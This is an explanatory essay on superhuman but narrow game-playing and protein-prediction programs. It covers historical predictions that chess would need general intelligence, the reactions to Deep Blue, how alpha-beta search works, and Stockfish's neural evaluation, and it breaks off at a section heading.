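# Chess, Go and Protein Structure Prediction as Superhuman Narrow Systems without General Cognition

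## What counts as superhuman, narrow and general

Since the late 1990s, computer programs have overtaken the best humans at chess, Go and poker, and they now predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins better than any group of scientists. None of these programs can do anything else. Stockfish, a free program that plays and analyses chess, beats every living human at the game but cannot play draughts. Its official version plays standard chess and two variants in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled order, according to the Stockfish project's FAQ. A human grandmaster could learn draughts in an afternoon, and could also do unrelated tasks such as booking a train. The puzzle is how a program can have so much skill at one task and so little at any other, and whether the explanation lies in the nature of intelligence or only in the nature of chess.

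### Narrow systems, general cognition and two kinds of task

A narrow system is built or trained for a single task, or a small family of tasks, and cannot do others. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, gives a similar definition, and its examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. It also includes the voice assistant Siri, so the term can cover systems that do a fairly wide range of tasks.

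General cognition combines a broad internal model of the world with the ability to reason, plan and learn across unrelated domains. Humans are the standard example. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) note that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn the other's skill, whereas a human can learn both by watching. On their account, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a narrow ability like the bee's.

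Some researchers deny that human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is not good at chess compared with a computer and only looks good because other humans are worse. On this view, evolution fitted people to a particular range of tasks, which they mistake for everything because they cannot perceive what lies outside it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that no brain ever has enough. They are probably right, but this matters little for chess engines. A grandmaster who can also cook, argue about politics and learn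 to drive has general cognition in the ordinary, limited sense, even if there are tasks that no human could ever learn.

Tasks can also be classified as closed or open-world. The rules of a closed task settle in advance every possible input, every allowed output and the measure of success. Noughts and crosses is closed. Chess is too, but it is still hard because it has far too many positions for anyone to list a good move for each. In an open-world task, unforeseen kinds of input, event or goal can matter. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made nearly the same distinction, between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs will be given pictures of unfamiliar cats, but its designers expected that. A robot that has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen will encounter things that nobody anticipated.

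### Three senses of "general"

Arguments about whether a game-playing program is "general" often treat three separate questions as one: how many tasks the program performs, what computation it carries out, and whether the method that produced it would work on other problems.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a grid for grading AI systems by performance and generality. It defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and divides it into just two columns, narrow and general. Stockfish goes in the narrow column. General language models, which are trained on broad text and other data instead of for one task, go in the general column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to having only two columns and proposed five levels, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Adding levels seems right, because an engine that can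 handle shuffled starting positions is slightly broader than one that can't, though nobody would call either of them general.

The range of tasks a system can perform does not reveal how it works inside. Morris and colleagues deliberately left inner processes out of their grid because capabilities are easier to measure. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) made the same choice in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as versatile as a person). They divided human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and proposed testing what a system accomplishes in each, whatever the mechanism. A chess engine would accomplish nothing in most of them.

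Grading systems by the breadth of what they can do is sensible for products, but it cannot settle whether a given system has general cognition. A grandmaster who could communicate only through chess moves would look like a narrow system from outside. Conversely, a system that folds both proteins and laundry might, on Goldfeder and colleagues' analysis, match the specialists only by sending each job to a separate specialised part.

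Strong chess looks like evidence of a capable mind because, Chollet argues, in humans it is. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would have served for other things too. A program's makers can instead give it skill by building in their own knowledge of the game or by supplying practically unlimited practice, and the intelligence on display is then partly theirs. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) applies similar reasoning to the language model GPT-4, arguing that a high mark in a law exam is much better evidence that a human can practise law than that a machine can, because in humans the two abilities go together.

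Defenders of machine intelligence have long complained that critics move the goalposts each time a machine succeeds at something. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the process of acquiring a skill with the skill that results. His reply depends on his definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, under which no score at a single game could demonstrate intelligence. Someone who starts from a different definition will want to look at what a particular program computes before ruling out that it is intelligent.

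AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes it as potentially generalizable and as a step towards general AI. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes it as narrow because it needed more than five million practice games and could not transfer its skill to a different game. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, since the training method worked on three games, while each trained player plays only the game it trained on. Goldfeder and colleagues find the same split among definitions of AGI, some of which are based on what a system can already do and others on what it can learn to do.

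### The parts of a game-playing program

Search means examining future moves and replies before choosing a move. People do it when they plan a phone call ("if she can't do Tuesday, I'll offer Thursday"). In the simplest version, a chess engine tries each of its moves and each reply, scores every resulting position, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best answer. Then it starts again one half-move deeper. White has 20 possible moves at the start, and players usually have more later on, so the number of positions grows very fast with depth. The Stockfish developers put the practical limit of this exhaustive search at eight or perhaps ten half-moves, even for a machine that scores millions of positions per second.

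Since the search has to stop somewhere, the program needs an evaluation function, a rule or network that scores a position without playing it to the end. An estate agent similarly prices a house from its floor area and street before anyone makes an offer.

In many newer systems, neural networks do part of this work. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs are good. A policy network proposes moves that are likely to be good, without working through every possibility. A value network estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Look-ahead is the broader term for any computation about future moves, whether in an explicit search or inside a trained network.

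Self-play is training in which a system improves by playing against versions of itself, without a coach. For a machine, this depends on a simulator, a program that returns the exact result of any action, so that practice takes few resources. A loan spreadsheet is a small simulator because it shows the monthly payment at any interest rate without anyone having to borrow money. The rules of chess are enough to build a simulator of the game, but there is no exact simulator of a stranger's kitchen.

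Games also differ in what the players can see. In games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, players can see everything that matters. In games of imperfect information, some of it is hidden. Poker is one example, because a good bet depends on cards that the player cannot see.

### What "superhuman" requires

Superhuman means better than the best human experts at a defined task, under stated conditions. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* calls the usual phrase, "super-human performance", a vague term, and it is vague when the conditions are left out. Anyone who makes the claim should state the human baseline, the time limit and the test distribution, which is the range of cases the test draws from.

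Whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on which humans it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is reasonable for everyday abilities but not for chess, which most of those adults would play poorly. Morris and colleagues compare systems only with people who have the relevant skill, and call a system "superhuman" only if it outperforms 100% of humans. They put Stockfish, AlphaZero and AlphaFold in this top class, but place Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading Go professionals, one class lower, with systems that reach the 99th percentile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, counts Deep Blue and the AlphaGo programs as superhuman. The case for Deep Blue rests mainly on a match won against a champion, which supports either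 classification.

In chess and Go, the human baseline is the opponent. Protein structure prediction has no opponent, so the baseline is the predictions of the best scientists, and a laboratory measurement of the real structure shows who came closer. Superhuman performance is harder to establish in many language and image tasks, where the "correct" answer is whatever human annotators wrote down, so a system that is better than the annotators is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) addresses this problem and contrasts it with two-player games, where beating a legendary player is enough to show superhuman performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) judged that claims of superhuman performance in natural language understanding (NLU) were poorly grounded at the time, and recommended better training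 and pay for the humans in the comparison.

Time limits matter because people blunder when they hurry, so a program can be superhuman at fast chess and not yet at slow chess. When at least one player is rated 2400 or more, FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, accepts a game for its ratings only if each player has at least 120 minutes, assuming a 60-move game. The Stockfish developers base their engine's published win probabilities on games with 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds per move, and a result under one of these time limits may not hold under the other.

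The test distribution affects the measured gap between chess engines, which is easy to overlook because every ordinary game begins from the same position. Top engines now draw almost every game against each other from balanced openings. Testers therefore use openings that give one side a clear advantage, which widens the measured gap between the same engines.

### Elo ratings and their limits

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which carry the name of their inventor Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master. The rating is a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score. If the players have ratings A and B, then for the player with rating A

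expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Suppose A is 2800 and B is 2600. Then (B − A)/400 is −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 76 points. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not distinguish them. FIDE in practice reads expected scores from a fixed table, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to it. At a gap of 200 points the two agree. At 400 the formula gives 0.91 and the table 0.92.

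The same calculation can also convert a match result into a rating difference. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match between two engines that ends with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. To a chess player this is a convincing victory, but the winner has scored 58.5%, which corresponds to a rating difference of only about 60 points.

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every player on the list would change none of them, and FIDE's regulations call the scale arbitrary. A rating therefore has meaning only within its pool, the group of players whose results against one another produced it. *Chess rating systems*, a help page from the free chess site Lichess, explains why a player's ratings on different sites do not match. FIDE uses Elo, while Chess.com and Lichess use two versions of a later system called Glicko. New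 players start at 1500 on Lichess and choose their own starting rating on Chess.com. Even if everyone used the same system, ratings would not be comparable, because the players in each pool are different.

Computer rating lists are another rating pool, and the one most likely to mislead. Stockfish 15.1, from late 2022, was rated above 4000 on some of them, while Carlsen's peak FIDE rating is 2882. From these ratings, the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.0016, or one draw in roughly 300 games. That estimate is worthless because the 4000 comes from games between engines and the 2882 from games between humans. In *elo ratings in stockfish*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, Kaufman treated it as common knowledge that engine ratings overstate differences in human terms. FIDE's table doesn't help either, because it gives the stronger player an expected score of 1.0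 for any gap above 735 points. The Stockfish developers consider it almost impossible to rate their engine on the human scale, because a human would first have to play it long enough to get a handful of wins and draws.

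## Early predictions that chess would need general intelligence

In the mid-1970s the best chess programs played like good amateurs. Several people who had thought hard about computers and minds expected programs to overtake the champions only by becoming intelligent in a much broader sense, and their reasons were better than they look now.

### The predictions

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950), the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory, set out one of the first detailed plans for a chess program. He gave four reasons to start with chess: its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, its discrete structure suits a digital computer, and people generally believe that playing it well requires thinking. Success would therefore force them either to admit that a machine can think or to "further restrict our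 concept of 'thinking'". Shannon did not say which he would choose, and he never claimed that a chess machine could do anything else. He thought machines for translating languages and orchestrating melodies were possible too, but he listed them as separate machines.

In their 1958 paper *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They were building a chess program themselves, and they wanted it to reason as a strong player does.

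In a 1957 lecture written with Newell and quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. He also predicted that in the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Most decisions that matter, such as how to word a sick-leave policy, have vague goals and no known procedure for reaching them, and people make them by judgement and intuition. Newell and Simon based their forecasts on the belief that judgement and intuition consist largely of heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow down the possibilities. They already had a program that used heuristics to find proofs of theorems. If they were right, computers would master chess as part of a general advance in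 problem-solving. The chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat every human player. Programs with that ability might exist, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He argued that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", which means to stop following the rules of an activity and look at it from outside. He concluded that a program able to do this could not be confined to chess.

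According to a 2019 book by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, Hofstadter's confidence came from his friendship with Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player who studied how experts differ from programs. Experts recognise a position as a type that calls for a certain kind of strategy. Hearst argued that programs without this general ability to see patterns and grasp abstract concepts would never reach the level of the best humans.

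Newell and Simon expected general methods to win at chess, while Hofstadter expected the winning program to be generally intelligent. The success of a narrow program like Stockfish contradicts only Hofstadter's prediction.

### The argument and where it went wrong

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Strong human players rely on judgement, analogy and planning.
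2. No machine can search chess to the end of the game.
3. So a machine that beats them must choose what to examine, and judge what it finds, in something like the human way.
4. Those faculties are not specific to chess, so the machine would be generally intelligent.

The premise about human players was sound. Shannon cited the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. In one case, the master considered 44 positions.

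The impossibility of exhaustive search was sound too, and still is. Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so that one move by each side gives about 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would, he wrote, need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. (The sum actually comes to about 10^106 years.)

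The mistake was to conclude that a machine that cannot search everything must select moves as humans do. It can instead search every move to a limited depth and score the resulting positions with an evaluation function. Shannon called this method type A. He expected it to be slow and weak, since looking three moves ahead for each side already meant about a billion positions. He preferred type B programs, which would follow forcing lines such as checks and captures further and skip pointless ones. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger.

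The selective programs also sometimes threw out good moves. If the machine was fast enough, crudely imitating a master's judgement worked worse than using no judgement at all. Deep Blue apparently still skipped some moves deep in its search, but a fixed rule for skipping moves doesn't require general intelligence.

Edgar Allan Poe had made a related mistake in the nineteenth century about the Maelzel Automaton, a supposed chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside. Poe rightly suspected a hidden human, but one of his reasons was that the Automaton sometimes lost. He assumed that a real machine would always win, which Shannon called a non sequitur. Those who later predicted that chess would need general intelligence overlooked the possibility that a machine could play imperfectly and without human judgement, yet still better than any human.

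Some people at the time thought search might be enough, or nearly so. Shannon warned against designing the machine's strategy "in our own image". Computers are fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition, so he thought they should rely more than humans do on "brutal calculation", with a little selection to help. Around 1969, the programmers David Slate and Larry Atkin gave up selective search and had their program examine every move. After Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's chess prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. He allowed that hindsight might be deceiving him.

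### Reactions to Deep Blue

Deep Blue won the first game of that match, in February 1996, but Kasparov won overall. By then a decade of progress in computer chess had changed Hofstadter's mind. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on the match carried by The Spokesman-Review, quotes him: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that one could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

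Simon drew a different conclusion from the same match. He admitted he had not foreseen that computers would match people through brute force rather than selectivity. But Deep Blue also had a sophisticated evaluation system and discarded useless possibilities, so he thought it combined the same elements as a human player in different proportions, and he was willing to call that thinking. The philosopher John Searle, who has long argued that computation alone cannot produce a mind, did not consider it thinking. He asked whether Deep Blue worried about its wife being bored by the length of the games, and compared it to a pocket calculator.

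Kasparov lost the rematch against Deep Blue in May 1997. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had told his students a year earlier that such a result was many years off, then wrote a well-known defence of the machine, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). He conceded that Deep Blue was too narrow to count as properly intelligent, since it could not pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that it had no intelligence at all because it only searched "blindly". He argued that any successful explanation of intelligence will have to build it out of small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the brain's neurons presumably work that way. If a grandmaster's skill turned out to consist of comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, we would call it insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, while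 a computer that made the same comparisons openly would look mechanical. McDermott likened denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because its wings don't flap, and concluded that the machine was a "little bit" intelligent.

Hofstadter and McDermott used the same comparison to reach opposite conclusions. They agreed that the machine got to the same result by a different route, but disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to the result or the route, which no chess match could settle. Davis and McDermott disagreed in a similar way about knowledge. McDermott credited Deep Blue with knowing a tremendous amount about one tiny area. Davis thought it knew astonishingly little even about chess, because it could not say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Davis's examples bear more directly on general cognition, because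 a person who has learned chess can answer such questions without extra training, while Deep Blue had no way to answer them.

Davis also tried to defend part of Hofstadter's 1979 prediction. He argued that Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping outside the game to work out where the machine was weak, which is the ability Hofstadter had in mind. Kasparov lost the rematch a year later. Davis had anticipated such a loss, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be immeasurably more adaptable than one who can't. That is very plausible, but it is a claim about abilities outside chess, and Hofstadter's prediction was about chess.

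### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made a different complaint when he reviewed a history of computer chess a month after the rematch. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) cites a remark by the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod that chess is the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists learned a great deal from Drosophila, the fruit fly, because it is cheap and breeds quickly. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. He said there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

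McCarthy named three human methods that chess programs had dropped or never acquired but that programs would need for harder problems. The first was discarding unpromising moves early. The second was analogy. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a parallel position, whereas the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. The third was partitioning, which means considering regions of the board separately and then how they interact. He suggested imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32. Humans would play it almost as well as the normal game, but programs of the existing type could not search it deeply.

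McCarthy accepted chess as a subject for research but thought the tournaments rewarded the wrong thing. He proposed new ones with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a standard machine, so that a program could win only by using its calculations well. His criticism stands up better than Hofstadter's prediction because it doesn't depend on what winning requires. He did make a prediction of that kind about Go, for which he called partitioning the position "absolutely necessary". AlphaGo later beat the best Go players although its designers hadn't programmed such a step, but its networks may have learned one.

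### Did the critics move the goalposts?

The complaint that critics keep changing the test was common well before Deep Blue. Newell (1983) observed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that people deny machines whichever mental abilities "seem problematic at the time". They denied machines purpose in the 1940s, intelligence in the 1950s, and the ability to learn in the 1960s, once programs could solve problems.

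Hofstadter appears to have changed his view of chess. In 1979 he counted it as a creative activity on a par with composing music. In 1996 he called it cerebral and without deep emotional qualities, and said that music and writing require a soul. In the same newspaper report, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without being audited.

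The usual reply is that chess was always a bad test. Searle pointed out that both players see everything and that every position has a best move, so a machine that beats us at it matters no more than one that adds faster. Shannon had made the same observation about the game in 1950, decades before a machine beat the world champion. He had recommended chess partly because it was so sharply defined, which also allowed a program to win with calculation and little else.

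The reply seems right about Deep Blue. Hofstadter had said that unbeatable chess requires general intelligence. Then Deep Blue played world-champion chess, and everyone, including McDermott, could see on separate grounds that it was not generally intelligent. It made sense to give up the supposed requirement. Continuing to treat great chess as proof of a general mind, while making an exception for this one machine, would have been moving the goalposts. Chollet's later distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones supports the same conclusion.

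The charge is stronger against people who replace a failed test with another they have examined no better. Hofstadter did this with music, but he had at least committed himself in advance, in the 1979 book, and he did not explain the result away. David Cope wrote a program called EMI that imitated the styles of famous composers. Hofstadter had a pianist play two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI, to an audience at the Eastman School of Music. Many of the music faculty there mistook EMI's for Chopin's. Hofstadter told Mitchell that the program terrified him.

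### Hofstadter on language models

In 2014 Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, but he still doubted that Deep Blue's victory had been worth much. In a 2013 profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said the machine's play revealed nothing about how people play chess or how Kasparov understands a board.

General language models shook him far more. In a 2023 podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes in part, he named Kasparov's defeat as the first of a series of supposedly unreachable goals that "started toppling", followed by Go, translation and poetry. He had never expected deep thinking from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. Earlier in the interview, he explained why he could no longer dismiss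 what such systems write. According to Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, his test for meaning is whether symbols track things in the world coherently and over a long time. ChatGPT still produced nonsense, including a "proof" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd, but much of its output met this test. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking brings some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew where on it we stood.

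Two years later, Hofstadter sounded less sure that the machines were thinking, but he was just as worried about them. In June 2025 he said that humanity was playing with fire, in an email exchange published in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025). The next month, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed that a chatbot had become conscious. Hofstadter found nothing in the chatbot's text that "resembles genuine reflection, genuine thinking". He was judging that reader's transcripts and dozens like them, so the letter doesn't strictly contradict the interview. But he also wrote that language models bat phrases around glibly on any subject, which is hard to reconcile with what he had told Kim.

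The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that language models undermine not only the chess prediction but also the idea, which many readers took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that the secret of intelligence lies in self-reference. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) points out that nobody built self-reference into language models, and that their ability to talk about themselves was a by-product of learning to talk about everything else. He admits that a follower of Hofstadter could say that the loops emerge in training, but doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about the models. Hofstadter imagined a program that could beat anyone at chess but preferred to discuss poetry. In a sense, its two abilities arrived separately, chess in 1997 in a machine that could not converse, and conversation a quarter of a century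 later in systems that nobody had designed for chess. Aaronson praises Hofstadter for not inventing reasons why the models' success doesn't count. This seems a little generous after the 2025 letter, although the letter was mainly about consciousness, which Aaronson agrees is still mysterious.

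## How Deep Blue and Stockfish play chess

Deep Blue and Stockfish both choose their moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions they reach, although Deep Blue filled two refrigerator-sized cabinets and Stockfish runs on a phone.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black has three possible replies to each. A program that looks two half-moves ahead has nine positions to score. A score of +1 means White is ahead by roughly the value of a pawn, and −1 means Black is.

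| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, +2, +1 | 0 |
| B | −1, +4, +9 | −1 |
| C | +3, +1, +2 | +1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each move is worth the smallest number in its row. Move B could lead to the best position in the table, +9, but Black would never allow it. White picks the move with the largest value, which is C. This procedure is called minimax because it alternates between taking the minimum and the maximum. A deeper search repeats this at every level, passing the scores back up from the end of each line.

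Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that White can count on at least 0. The first reply to B scores −1, so the program can drop B without scoring the other two. Black will choose either that reply or one that is worse for White, so B is worth at most −1, which is less than the 0 White can get from A. The program has to score all three replies to C, so it scores seven of the nine positions and still picks C. Alpha is the score White can already count on, and beta is the equivalent limit for Black.

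The number of positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If it had started with C, it would have found that White could get +1. It could then have rejected A after the first reply (0) and B after the first reply (−1), evaluating only five positions in total.

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18, possible sequences of 12 half-moves. At 200 million positions a second, roughly Deep Blue's speed, searching them all would take about 535 years. If the program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta pruning would reduce the search to about 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion, positions, which would take 18 seconds. The exponent halves because the program has to check every move for one side but needs only one good answer from the other. With this move ordering, the same amount of computing reaches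 nearly twice the depth.

Programs can't know the best move before searching, so they have to guess which order to search moves in. They usually search one half-move deep, then two, then three, and use each result to sort the moves for the next round. The shallow rounds take little time compared with the last one. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists this technique among the standard improvements to alpha-beta, along with storing the results for positions already searched, which saves time because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

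Even with perfect move ordering, a program would have to examine about 10^62 positions to search a game of 80 half-moves to the end, so it still depends on its evaluation function.

### How Deep Blue worked

*Computer Chess and Search*, a 1991 survey, describes a playoff victory by Belle, a chess machine that predated Deep Blue, as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than compensates for a lack of chess knowledge. It adds that AI researchers still did not readily accept the idea. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, built its predecessor, Deep Thought, partly to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*).

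Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips, spread over 30 processors. Each chip could list the legal moves in a position, score the position and run a small alpha-beta search. The ordinary processors searched the first part of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few half-moves. Schaeffer compares the machine's 200 million positions a second with about two a second for a human, and admires the human champions for holding out so long.

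Human players improve differently. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, describes research by the psychologist Neil Charness, who followed one player for nine years from weak amateur to leading Canadian master. By the end, the player analysed positions no more extensively than at the start, but knew far more about chess.

The main technical account of Deep Blue is by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), three of the people who built it. They attribute its success to several things besides the chips, including "a strong emphasis on search extensions". A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position. If the last half-move in a line is White's queen taking a pawn, the score will show White a pawn ahead, even if Black's next move would capture the queen. An extension makes the program search further along lines like this. Deep Blue extended a line when one side had only one good reply,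 because a sequence of forced moves takes little computation to follow and often decides the game. In three minutes it typically searched about 12 half-moves deep, and much further along the forced lines.

The chip's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, from a knight on a particular square to complicated arrangements of pawns around a king, and added up their values. The team chose the features and set most of the values by hand. They tried to include every rule of evaluation in the chess books, and added others for kinds of position that computers typically misjudged. Deep Blue therefore contained a great deal of human chess knowledge, although it is often described as pure brute force.

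Writing such a function is harder than it sounds, because the program follows its rules even in positions where they make no sense. In the 1940s the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a chess program and, with no computer to run it on, worked out its moves with pencil and paper. Hoekenga reports that Turing's rules made the program advance pawns whenever possible and play some moves that even a weak player would avoid.

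Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, prepared an opening book for Deep Blue of about 4,000 positions, with a recommended move for each. For positions outside the book, the machine could consult a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and give a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen successfully. It also had endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with five or fewer pieces and of some with six.

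People therefore supplied the rules of chess, the search method, the features and most of their values, and the openings. The machine calculated which of billions of possible continuations led to a position that scored well by these human standards. People also decided to build the endgame tables, but computers filled them in by working backwards from checkmate. Because the entries are exact, the machine no longer depended on human judgement at that stage.

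### The 1997 match

Kasparov, who had once said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to write the best plays, won the first game of the rematch easily. In the second game he offered a pawn as bait, since chess programs usually took undefended pieces. Deep Blue ignored it and continued its attack, which Hoekenga writes looked "eerily human" to Kasparov and many spectators. Kasparov resigned, and the next day people following the match online showed that he could have drawn. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov played an opening he had not used since 1982, got his moves in the wrong order, and resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

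Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened in the second game and demanded the machine's logs, although nobody has produced evidence of intervention. IBM gave him the logs the day after the match. He complained that they listed the lines Deep Blue had considered but did not show why it chose the one it played. In a program like this, there is little more to explain, because it played the move whose line had the highest score, and the score came from adding up features. If the features that favoured its attack were together worth more than a pawn, it would not take the pawn, and this required no strategy in the human sense.

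A single match does not prove much about strength. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 is 58%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 60 Elo points, and over six games luck could easily account for it. Kasparov had won the previous year's match 4 to 2 against a weaker version of the machine. Most of the evidence that chess programs are better than people comes from after the 1997 match.

### Stockfish and its neural network

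Tord Romstad, Marco Costalba and Joona Kiiski released Stockfish in 2008, and a community of volunteers now develops it. It uses alpha-beta search, as Deep Blue did, with many additional rules for skipping or extending lines.

Since 2013 Stockfish's developers have tested changes to the program with a system called Fishtest. Volunteers' computers play tens of thousands of games between the new version and the old one, and the project keeps the change only if the result passes a statistical test. By November 2026 Fishtest had run more than 10 billion games. The system replaces the judgement of an expert like Benjamin with measurement, although people still come up with most of the ideas.

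Until 2020, Stockfish, like Deep Blue, scored positions with a function that experts had written by hand. That August the developers added a small neural network of a type called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which Yu Nasu had invented two years earlier for shogi. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from the evaluations of millions of positions that a program had searched to moderate depth. In effect, it learned to estimate the result of such a search without running one.

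The network is called "efficiently updatable" because the program can update its first layer after each move instead of recalculating it. The network's inputs record which piece stands on which square, and its first layer adds together a column of numbers for each piece. A full calculation might involve 30 columns, but an ordinary move changes the position of only one piece, so the program can subtract the column for the old square and add the one for the new square. This saves a lot of computation because alpha-beta has to score an enormous number of positions, most of them one move away from a position it has just scored.

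Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against its predecessor, according to the Stockfish developers. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the engines swapping colours. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) reports a rating gain of about 130 points.

Stockfish used both kinds of evaluation for a while, until its developers deleted the hand-written one in the summer of 2023. They announced the change with Stockfish 16.1. According to project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a Lichess forum post, the hand-written evaluation was by then about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. Both evaluations fed the same search, so the difference shows how much an engine's strength can depend on judging positions well.

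Developers still choose the network's inputs, though they no longer write chess rules for it. In Stockfish 18 they added inputs that show directly which pieces are under threat, and in Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they added inputs for pairs of pawns. The training data has changed more. The developers trained the latest network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero that learned from self-play. Much of Stockfish's evaluation therefore comes from another program's games against itself, and only indirectly from grandmasters.

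### How strong Stockfish is now

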